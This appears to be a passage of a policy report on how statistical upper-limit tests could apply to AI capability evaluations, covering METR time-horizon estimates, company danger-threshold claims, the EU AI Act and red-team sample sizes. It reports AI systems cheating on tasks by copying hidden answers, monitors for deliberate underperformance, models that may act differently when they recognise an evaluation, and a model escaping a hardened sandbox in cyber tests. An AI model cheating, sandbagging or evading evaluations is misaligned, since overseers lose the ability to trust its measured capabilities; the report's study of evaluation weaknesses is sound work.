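GPT-5.6 Sol passes or fails on the same attempts at the same tasks, depending only on how METR scores the cheating. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded that the system was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, but it based that on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

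At four hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail a presumed-above test under all three scoring rules, but a weaker system's result could depend on which rule is used. In the earlier calculation, a developer has 14 independent four-hour tasks, and its system can solve at most three and still pass. The system might solve three properly and cheat on two.

- If cheating counts as failure, the score is 3 out of 14. A system with a four-hour horizon would do that badly only 3% of the time, so the developer has proved compliance.
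- If the two attempts are dropped, the score is 3 out of 12. The figure is now 7%, and the system fails.
- If cheating counts as success, the score is 5 out of 14, the figure is 21%, and the system fails.

METR's usual rule makes sense for someone who wants to avoid exaggerating what AI can do. In an upper-limit test, however, the rule makes a system that cheats more often more likely to pass, because it gives that system a shorter horizon. An evaluator can't treat the rate of cheating as a fixed property of the system. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions also influence it, so whoever writes them can influence the verdict.

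When a system copies a hidden answer, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the work, so the attempt is best treated as missing data. Removing such attempts is not neutral. It left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. A regulator could instead require the evaluator to fix the bug and repeat the attempt or, where that is impossible, require the system to pass under every scoring rule. As with the two one-sided tests, adding a condition cannot raise the consumer's risk.

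### Upper bounds beyond 16 hours

GPT-5.6 Sol's upper bound of 40 hours is longer than any task in the suite, and 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work. Both numbers come from extending the fitted curve past the data.

With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, a system with a horizon of 300 hours solves 80% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 3,000 hours solves 94%. To tell these two systems apart, an evaluator would have to detect a difference of 14 percentage points with a few very long tasks. Some bootstrap rounds happen to leave out the tasks that the system failed, and the fitted curve then crosses 50% at thousands of hours. If a system solved every task, the data would set no upper bound on its horizon.

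Extrapolation usually makes it harder for a developer to prove compliance, but it can also make it easier. In the table above, GPT-5.6 Sol passes the 50-hour limit under METR's usual scoring, although METR has no 40-hour tasks to check the upper bound. A regulator could prevent such passes by refusing any upper bound above 16 hours, METR's limit for reliable measurements.

METR has started to build longer tasks. Its original chart ends with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on METR's measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, including some more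 open-ended tasks. In one, AI systems had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but they rely more on judgements that the interval leaves out. Estimated human times are less reliable than measured ones. When people rather than a program score the work, stricter scoring makes the horizon shorter. This would favour the developer, so a regulator would need to fix the scoring standard in advance.

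Changing the set of tasks can also move a system to the other side of the limit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, coding agents succeeded on 46% of its own researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through these two figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours, well below a four-hour limit, while METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was 11.3 hours.

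The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that charts like METR's badly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He may be right about everyday use. But he acknowledges that some failures in OpenAI's data could come from vague instructions or broken tools, and a legal limit would presumably cover what a system can do when someone sets it up well. The developer also controls which of its own tasks enter the data. A bootstrap of either set of tasks would not reveal the gap between them.

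### Why weak testing favours the developer

A poor set-up in a time-horizon test, such as too little computing power, unsuitable software tools or a badly worded prompt, lowers the estimate itself and so helps the developer show that the system is below the limit. Sloppy blood analysis in a generic-drug study doesn't help the drug maker in this way.

More precise testing then makes the problem worse. Suppose a system has a true horizon of six hours, but a weak set-up makes it perform like a three-hour system. With a good set-up, it would pass a four-hour limit less than 2% of the time at any of the three levels of precision in the first section. With the weak set-up, it passes 10% of the time in the crude test, 17% in the middling one and 68% in the careful one. The careful test usually shows, correctly, that the horizon with the weak set-up is below four hours, but the regulator wants to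 know the horizon with a better set-up.

Drug researchers can often check for the equivalent mistake. In a heart-rhythm study, blood samples show how much of the drug the volunteers absorbed. Nobody can take a similar measurement of how much of an AI system's ability a test has brought out.

Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for a fair test. OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, access to the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. It warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

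### A reference system as a positive control

An older system with a known horizon, run in the same set-up, could serve as a positive control, as moxifloxacin does in a heart-rhythm study. The regulator would have to decide how far below its usual horizon this reference system could score before the new system's result was rejected. METR's two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks gave 122 and 164 minutes, so even a sound test may not reproduce an earlier figure closely. If the regulator accepted any result of at least two-thirds of the reference system's usual horizon, a set-up that cut every horizon by a third would pass about half the time.

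To allow for a fault of that size, the regulator could require the new system's upper bound to be below 2 hours 40 minutes, two-thirds of the four-hour limit. With METR's typical interval, a system would then need a true horizon of about 1 hour 6 minutes to have an 80% chance of passing, compared with 1 hour 40 minutes without the allowance. Repeating the reference run several times would burden the developer less than staying that far below the limit, because it would measure the set-up's shortfall more precisely.

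The control would not detect errors in the time-horizon scale itself. Researchers have measured moxifloxacin's effect, in milliseconds, in many separate studies, but a reference system's "known" horizon comes from METR's own tasks, human times and curve. If the human times are wrong by a factor of 2.3, the reference system will still reproduce its usual figure, and the new system's horizon will be wrong by the same factor. An independent check would need a second suite with different tasks, timed with different people.

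Testing a reference system would also miss faults that affect only the new system, even if the developer acted in good faith. An older system might run well with software designed for it, while a newer one needs a larger token budget or different tools. Similarly, if the reference system rarely cheats, it will score normally under every scoring rule, and its result won't help determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11 hours or 71. The test also wouldn't reveal whether the new system deliberately underperformed. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) addressed that possibility for GPT-5 with an AI review of the model's reasoning and a checklist for OpenAI to answer.

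Moxifloxacin is the same molecule every year, but developers update and withdraw AI systems, so a reference system with a horizon near the limit may soon be unavailable. The regulator would need a guarantee that an unchanged copy stays available, and a new reference system whenever the limit moves.

The developer could catch some faults that a reference system misses by repeating part of the new system's test with twice the token budget, or with different agent software written by someone else. If the horizon rises noticeably, the first set-up was too weak and its upper bound should not count. If it stays the same, the regulator has some evidence that the budget and software were not holding the system back, though a better set-up that nobody tried might still raise the horizon.

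## Developers' claims that a model is below a danger threshold

AI companies and evaluators working with them already argue that new models are too weak to be dangerous. They mostly do so under the companies' own safety policies, which list dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how these arguments compare with an upper-limit test.

### METR's twenty hours

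METR's argument about OpenAI's models comes closest to such a test. In August 2025 METR concluded that GPT-5 and slightly better successors were unlikely to be dangerous, and in November it repeated the assessment for a newer coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both times it considered whether an AI system might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or might be able to obtain money and computers and keep itself running without human help.

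METR estimated the new model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Since both dangers could arise inside a company before it releases anything, METR also wanted to know how far OpenAI might get in the next six months:

1. A bootstrap produced many plausible pairs of current horizon and growth rate.
2. METR assumed that OpenAI might already have had a model this good for 60 days, and extended each pair forward from that earlier date.
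3. It took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

METR believed that most reasonable versions of this forecast would stay under 20 hours, and it judged that even 20 hours was below what a dangerous system would need. But it did not say how long a horizon would be enough, so the margin between 20 hours and a dangerous horizon is not quantified.

The argument for that part relies on what a 20-hour system would still get wrong. It would fail at least half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash game by playing it. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. Agents usually do worse in real settings than on benchmarks, and METR's own trial in early 2025 found little or no gain for experienced programmers. Finally, a tenfold speed-up leaves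 people only a tenth of the original time. Checking an AI system's code probably takes longer than that, so the system would have to work almost unsupervised.

These are good reasons to think that a horizon of 20 hours was not enough in late 2025, but METR's checks show that the forecast had a smaller margin than it seems. Removing seven faulty tasks and counting cheating as success raised the model's horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper bound of 17.4 hours. METR still considered this "far from concerning", which is fair for the model itself. But if the upper bound doubled every four months, it would reach 20 hours in less than a month.

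METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities and that METR had every technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these assurances. It also used confidential information from OpenAI to support the 20-hour figure, so outsiders cannot check that step. As with GPT-5, METR had an AI monitor check for deliberate underperformance. This safeguard resembled a positive control, because METR had earlier tested the monitor on artificial examples and found that it caught 79% of them.

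In the first version of its argument, for GPT-5, METR considered only "incremental" successors, meaning models that improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on its predecessor o3. A regulator can learn little about what a company will build next year from a claim that small improvements are safe. METR corrected this weakness in November by covering a period of calendar time instead, though it still assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

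By June 2026, the argument no longer worked for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a newer task suite, the upper bound on its time horizon was 40 hours under METR's usual scoring, twice the level METR had been willing to call safe.

### Claude Opus 4: close enough to count as over

Under Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, a model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic science education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, these safeguards also applied if the company had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so in effect Anthropic had to treat a model as above the threshold until it determined otherwise.

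The clearest numbers for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, come from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the system card released with the model, people with only basic internet resources scored an average of 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The ratio of these scores, which Anthropic calls uplift, was 2.53. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic called it too close to rule out ASL-3.

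An upper-limit test would have given the same answer. Anthropic reported both scores as plus or minus 13 points. If those are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the top of the 90% interval for the uplift is about 3.4, well above 2.8. The other usual readings of "plus or minus" give a higher bound. Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released at the same time, had an uplift of 1.70. Under the same assumptions, its upper bound is about 2.3, so it passes the test, and Anthropic released it without ASL-3.

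Anthropic's rule was still looser than a test because it didn't specify how close to the threshold an estimate could be. Suppose Anthropic would have accepted any estimate up to 2.5. With this much noise, a model whose true uplift was exactly 2.8 would then have passed about 27% of the time. To cap that risk at 5%, Anthropic would have had to reject any estimate above about 2.1.

The upper threshold of 5 had a different problem. When a control group scores 25%, the uplift ratio can't exceed 4, even if everyone using the model scores 100%. Anthropic gave a raw uplift of 0.8 as an alternative, but by the ratio alone, the trial could only show that a model was below the threshold, not above it.

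Anthropic handled another undecided result the opposite way. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled the danger out, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle range, and Anthropic commented that it remained below the rule-in threshold. Anthropic had other evidence in Sonnet's favour, including the trial and the views of outside biosecurity experts. Even so, on these tasks Anthropic required Opus to be shown safe but required only that Sonnet had not been shown to be dangerous.

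Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without having ruled out that it had reached the threshold. The company added filters that block help with biological weapons and strengthened its protection against theft of the model. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided on these measures before it knew whether they were needed, partly for practice, and might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

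### Astra: undecided for 25 days

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

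On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early tests, it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model, including training. Eleven days later, OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

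By 1 September OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but its training data might have included some of them, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test Astra used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

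Each working attack proves that the model can carry out such an attack, so a few successes could show that it had reached the threshold. Failed attempts could not have shown as easily that it was below the threshold, because a better prompt or more computing power might have succeeded. Even concluding that the model had reached the threshold took some judgement, since the framework gives no number for "many" systems and OpenAI's examples came mainly from browser software and one operating system.

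The Critical finding did not stop the release either. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough and planned to make Astra available soon, at first limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Part of its evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low, so its judgement of the safeguards, like its judgement of the model's abilities, had no fixed limit.

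### Claude Opus 5.5: below by comparison

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic's argument that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 is mostly a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to be below that threshold. It found only modest differences between the two models. Opus 5.5 also shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, and these limit how well it can substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its recent models Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

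A comparison like this is only as strong as the finding about the earlier model, which was already becoming less certain. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If each new model only has to differ modestly from the last one judged below the threshold, small gains can add up, as in biocreep. Anthropic reduced this risk by also checking whether specific weaknesses remained, but it set no margin for what counted as "modestly".

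### Compared with an upper-limit test

| | Limit | Error rate | Who decided | Effect of an undecided result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 20 hours, called safe; no danger level named | 2.5%, if the trend holds | METR, using OpenAI's assurances | none planned |
| Claude Opus 4 | uplift of 2.8 in one trial; expert judgement elsewhere | none | Anthropic | release with stricter safeguards |
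| Astra | "many" hardened systems | none | OpenAI | pause in work that lacked new controls |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ability to replace rare experts | none | Anthropic | not reached; Anthropic judged it below |

In the second and third cases, the default served the purpose of the presumed-above rule. Both companies acted without waiting for proof of danger and accepted the drawbacks while the question was open. Claude Opus 4 would have passed under simple acceptance because its estimate was inside the limit, so the default was clearly more cautious in that case.

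But the default applies only when the developer says it cannot rule something out, and the developer decides when to say that. A regulator that reads "we judge that the model is below CB-2" cannot tell whether a model exactly at the threshold would get the same verdict 5% of the time or 40%.

A developer can also change the threshold itself. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by a site that tracks company policies, describes how Anthropic reworded CB-2. The old text was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model meets the new one only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet, and the June finding that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers looks closer to the old wording. The contents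 list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes changes to both this threshold and the one for automated AI research. A company may have good reasons to improve a definition, but if the threshold were set by law, the company would not be the one changing it.

### Why the companies prefer judgement

Anthropic's main reason is that the tests are weak substitutes for the danger. In the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic wrote that a written plan is a much poorer guide to risk than a real attempt, which also takes laboratory skill, materials and persistence. It was also unsure how uplift in a trial translates to the real world. A precise upper bound on test performance would therefore not help much. Anthropic also keeps some thresholds and results secret because they are sensitive, though it shares the full assessment with its outside testing partners.

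Another reason is that models become too capable for the tests. One virology exam had a threshold of 22.1%, the average score of human experts, and by May 2025 even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored above it. Anthropic treated the exam as saturated and looked for evidence elsewhere. According to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 relies less on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

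A company can sometimes avoid judging whether a model is below a danger threshold. Anthropic promised to write, for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, a report on sabotage risk that meets its higher standard, so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what each model can do. This is the strongest form of the precautionary default, because no borderline test result can relax it, but it works only if the company can meet the higher standard.

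Critics often accept a company's verdict but object to the method behind it. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably had not reached CB-2, but says the finding depended heavily on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if those three were a random sample of such experts and none had found the model's help dangerous, the data would be compatible, at a 5% error rate, with up to 63% of such experts finding it dangerous.

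The same reviewers suspect that one automated test was too weak. People had two to three hours for a task on designing RNA sequences, while the model had one million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. As with time horizons, a weak set-up would favour the developer by making the model look less capable.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that he thought Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3 but that its process for deciding was "breaking down". Several months later, in *Claude Opus 5*, he complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes".

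This complaint is the strongest answer to the companies' second reason. Under the presumed-above rule, a model that saturates a test would fail until someone built a harder one. A company that relies instead on overall judgement can keep finding its models safe after its tests can no longer show it. The first reason is harder to answer, because a limit on bioweapons uplift would need a measurable proxy that experts trust, and they do not yet have one. But Anthropic chose a number for its 2025 trial and could have published an error rate with it.

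Outside testing does not yet fill the gap either. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 cites external testing as consistent with its finding that AI had not doubled the pace of the company's research. METR (2026), which tested this over ten business days, wrote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. For biological and chemical risks, the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found no sign that Anthropic had asked any third party to check its conclusion. They want an outside assessor to see all the non-public data, ask follow-up questions and publish a verdict, as the biosecurity group SecureBio has done for one of Anthropic's risk reports. SecureBio's verdict could embarrass Anthropic, but SecureBio cannot block a release the way FDA can keep a generic drug off the market.

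## The EU AI Act: rebutting a presumption and comparing with an approved model

The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computing that went into a model to determine when the developer has to make its case, whereas under a company's own safety policy, the developer decides when it can no longer rule out a danger.

The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that these risks are specific to the most advanced models and can have a significant impact on the EU market. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

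### Where the burden of proof lies

*Article 51* of the Act, as published on the European Commission's website, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by submitting, with the notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments do not demonstrate this, the Commission rejects them and the extra duties apply. Inconclusive evidence therefore counts against the provider, as it does under the presumed-above rule.

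Below 10²⁵ operations, the burden of proof moves to the Commission. It can still designate a model as having systemic risk, but it has to base the decision on criteria in an annex to the Act. EPA also switches presumptions when it tests groundwater, depending on whether it already has reason to believe a site is contaminated. Under the Act, the reason to presume systemic risk is heavy use of computing.

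A provider that fails to rebut the presumption can still sell its model if it meets the extra duties, whereas a generic drug that fails its equivalence study stays off the market. Wrongly failing an acceptable product therefore has milder consequences under the AI Act, so a regulator can more easily justify a strict test.

The deadline for rebutting the presumption may come before there is a finished model to test. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, training a model of this size takes considerable planning, and developers allocate the computing in advance. A provider may therefore know that it will cross the threshold long before the model is finished, and the two-week notification period starts when it knows. On a literal reading of Article 52, it would have to submit its arguments with that notification, so a statistical rebuttal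 would need a later deadline.

### An exact threshold and an inexact rebuttal

The Commission alone enforces these duties, through its AI Office. It bases its enforcement on its guidelines, though these do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm DLA Piper describes the criteria for a rebuttal as qualitative and discretionary. The provider has to supply the evidence. Showing that it has mitigated a risk is not enough, so a rebuttal has to concentrate on the model itself rather than the safeguards around it.

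The guidelines also give examples of how to decide whether a model is "general-purpose" at all, which is a related question. The European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. It makes an exception for a model that took 10²⁴ operations but can only transcribe speech competently, because it lacks the required range of abilities. That model is clearly narrow, so no confidence interval is needed to show it. A harder case would be a broadly capable model that took slightly more than 10²⁵ operations but is weaker than expected for that amount of training.

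The Act has no statistical test for that case. Article 51 mentions "indicators and benchmarks" but names none, and it sets no score limit or error rate. An exact compute threshold determines who carries the burden of proof, but the Act gives no numerical standard for meeting that burden. Two officials could both apply the law correctly to the same benchmark results and still disagree about whether the provider's arguments were "sufficiently substantiated". The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for ability but likes that providers can estimate it fairly easily.

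The Commission may be able to fill this gap without a new law. Article 51 requires it to adopt delegated acts, which are binding rules made under powers in the Act, to update the thresholds and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It could use a delegated act to name a task suite and set a limit on the time horizon. It would be in a stronger position than California's water regulator, because the Act already puts the burden of proof on the provider. A provider could still argue in court that a power to supplement benchmarks does not include a power to set an error rate.

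Someone would also have to run the tests. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules for the Commission's own evaluations of general-purpose models, including how it would select and involve independent experts.

Outsiders could learn little about how strong a rebuttal has to be, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments that providers submit or its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. The article limits repeated attempts only when the Commission has designated a model. The provider can then ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only with new reasons that have arisen since the decision. FDA lets firms repeat failed bioequivalence studies whenever they like, but requires them to disclose every one.

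### An earlier model as the reference

A provider might find it easier to show that a new model is no more dangerous than one the regulator has already accepted. Generic drug makers can take a similar shortcut by relying on the original drug's clinical trials. The EU's code of practice sets out measures that providers can take to meet the Act's duties. Work on the code in 2025 included the idea of "safely derived models", for which providers would be exempt from certain duties.

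The shortcut depends on how the reference model was assessed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that people often judge AI systems against existing systems, human or automated, that nobody formally certified. An argument that a system is "no worse than baseline" then shows only that the two are similar. The AI Act does not approve models the way FDA approves medicines, so the closest equivalent to an approved reference would be a model whose provider had successfully rebutted the presumption.

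| | Generic drug | New AI model compared with an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | the original medicine, with its own clinical trials | an earlier model, possibly never certified |
| What the test measures | total exposure and peak concentration | success on a set of tasks |
| Acceptable difference | 80–125% | no agreed margin |
| Differences that matter | too much or too little of the drug | greater dangerous ability, or weaker safeguards |
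| Next product | compared with the same original | may be compared with the newest accepted model |

The analogy is weakest in the second row. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, so if the same amount reaches the blood at the same speed, there is good reason to expect the same effect. Two AI models with the same score have no shared ingredient, and one may be much better at the few tasks that matter for safety. A regulator would have to compare the models on those tasks separately and check that the new model refuses harmful requests at least as reliably as the approved one. As with total exposure and peak concentration, the developer could test each claim at a 5% error rate.

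The approach in the last row of the table risks biocreep, which a regulator could prevent by comparing every model with the same reference. Developers' models would eventually become clearly more capable than that reference, so they could no longer use the shortcut and would need a full assessment, which a regulator should want at that point.

### Testing both models on the same tasks

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many tasks such a comparison needs. Developers often compress a model by storing its internal numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, and then claim that the compressed version is practically as good as the original. Singh tests this equivalence claim with TOST, using a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy in either direction and a 5% error rate for each one-sided test.

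The key to the calculation is that both models answer the same questions, as in a crossover study. Hard questions tend to defeat both models and easy ones defeat neither, so only the questions on which the models disagree help to show which is better. If the models are equally accurate and disagree on a share q of the questions, the number of questions needed is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / M)² × q,

where M is the margin, and 1.645 and 0.842 again stand for a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of passing. If each model answered different questions, 2p(1 − p) would replace q, where p is their accuracy.

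Suppose a reference model solves 50 of 100 four-hour tasks and a new model solves 52 of the same 100. The new model solves seven that the reference failed and fails five that the reference solved. A paired test puts the upper bound on the new model's advantage at 7.7 percentage points. If the two models had attempted different tasks, the same scores would give an upper bound of 13.6 points. With the slope used earlier for METR's curve, a 10-point advantage near a 50% success rate corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, so only the paired test shows that the new model's horizon is less than twice the reference's.

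Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public test results, covering models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. In the median comparison, the two versions disagreed on 12% of the questions. At that rate, testing against a 2-point margin takes 1,855 questions if both models answer the same ones, and 7,722 if they answer different ones. Using the same questions reduced the number needed by a factor of between 2.3, on a set of school maths problems, and 14.7, on a set of reasoning puzzles. The number needed depended more on how often the models disagreed than on how hard the questions were. A widely used general knowledge exam took 2,164 questions, but a harder science exam took only 749 because the models disagreed less often on it.

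Singh's sample sizes are too small for the test he describes. The formula is correct for a one-sided test, but an equivalence test has to rule out differences in both directions. With 1,855 questions, two equally accurate models would pass both one-sided tests only about 60% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 2,570 questions. A regulator that only wanted to rule out a more capable model could use Singh's figures unchanged.

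Pairing would probably save fewer tasks for a new generation of model. A compressed model is a close copy of its original, but two models with different training are likely to get different results more often. To rule out a 10-point advantage on four-hour tasks when the models are equally good, a developer would need about 75 paired tasks if the models' results differ on 12% of them and about 185 if they differ on 30%. Without pairing, it would need about 310. METR's estimate that paired comparisons make its error bars only "a bit smaller" suggests that 185 is more realistic than 75, or even too low.

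The same data show how much the choice of null hypothesis matters. An ordinary test found a significant difference in 390 of the 1,707 comparisons, so a rule that accepts any comparison without a significant difference would have accepted the other 77%. TOST with a 2-point margin accepted 121, or 7%. Around 70% of the comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence, often because the tests had too few questions.

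Equal accuracy can also hide large changes in individual answers. In 145 comparisons the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those the two disagreed on some questions. The most extreme case was a test of 198 questions, where the compressed model got 17% wrong that the original got right, and another 17% right that the original got wrong. Singh notes that exact ties are more likely by chance on such a short test.

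Singh also audited 16 published claims of equivalence from research papers, model descriptions and software vendors' documents. None declared a margin in advance or released the question-by-question results that an outsider would need to rerun the comparison. Ten did not quantify the claim. Of the 11 that reported enough detail to assess, only one had clearly tested too few questions for a 2-point margin, so most of these developers could have run an equivalence test on data they already had. The sample is small, and Singh does not claim that any of the models was worse than its original.

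The result would depend on the scoring rule as well as the margin. When Singh re-scored one model's answers to the maths problems with a different rule for extracting the final answer from the text, the model's accuracy rose from 23% to 57%. As with METR's treatment of cheating, a regulator would have to fix the scoring rule before the test.

### Harms that should almost never happen

A comparison of average scores suits abilities that a model shows often. But a regulator may want to show that a model almost never does something harmful, such as giving useful instructions for a weapon. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what one can conclude from a test with no harmful responses.

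If a model responds harmfully in 1% of trials, the chance of no harmful response in 299 independent trials is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A developer that runs 299 trials without a harmful response can therefore reject the hypothesis that the rate is 1% or higher. This upper-limit test has a 5% consumer's risk. It requires 2,995 trials for a limit of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%, all without a harmful response.

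The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight are large enough to test a 1% limit on the rate of harmful responses, but none is large enough for a 0.1% limit. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a commonly used set.

These figures limit the consumer's risk but not the producer's risk. With 299 trials, a model whose true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a model would need a true rate of about a thirteenth of the limit. Developers could plan a larger test that allows some harmful responses. If one is allowed, a 1% limit takes 473 trials, and the model at 0.5% passes 32% of the time. Giving that model an 80% chance of passing would take around 2,000 trials, with more harmful responses allowed.

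Kaur also points out that finding a difference between two models takes far more data than putting a limit on one model's harm rate. Detecting that a new model has half the harm rate of an old one, 0.5% instead of 1%, takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. Comparing this with the 299-prompt test is a little unfair, since that test would fail most models with a rate of 0.5%. But testing against a fixed limit still takes fewer trials than comparing with a reference model. Showing that a new model's rate is less than 0.5 percentage points above a reference's rate of 0.5% would take roughly 2,500 unpaired trials of each model, or 5,000 in total, compared with about 2,000 for a fixed limit of 1%.

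All of these numbers assume independent trials, but many prompts in the public sets are variations on the same request. If prompts come in families of 25 and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's approximate correction divides the number of trials by 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent trials, too few to support even a 1% limit. Test prompts also differ from what people type, and a clean result on one kind of prompt sets no limit on the harm rate for another. Kaur compared two of the test sets with 9,089 real user requests and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the requests. Most of the real requests were ordinary, so the comparison does not show how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

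Each trial can be much more informative when a skilled attacker runs it than when the prompts come from a fixed list. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of experts succeeds in 90% of its campaigns against a dangerous model and 10% of its campaigns against an acceptable one. Two independent campaigns would both fail 1% of the time against a dangerous model and 81% of the time against an acceptable one. If the team's success rate against acceptable models were 85% instead of 10%, nearly all of them would fail a test that requires two unsuccessful campaigns. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the experts adapt each prompt to the previous responses.

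To know how often a campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, a developer needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. Even this check would overstate the test's strength if the new model, unlike the control, behaved differently when it recognised an evaluation.

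### A failure rate that the regulator sets

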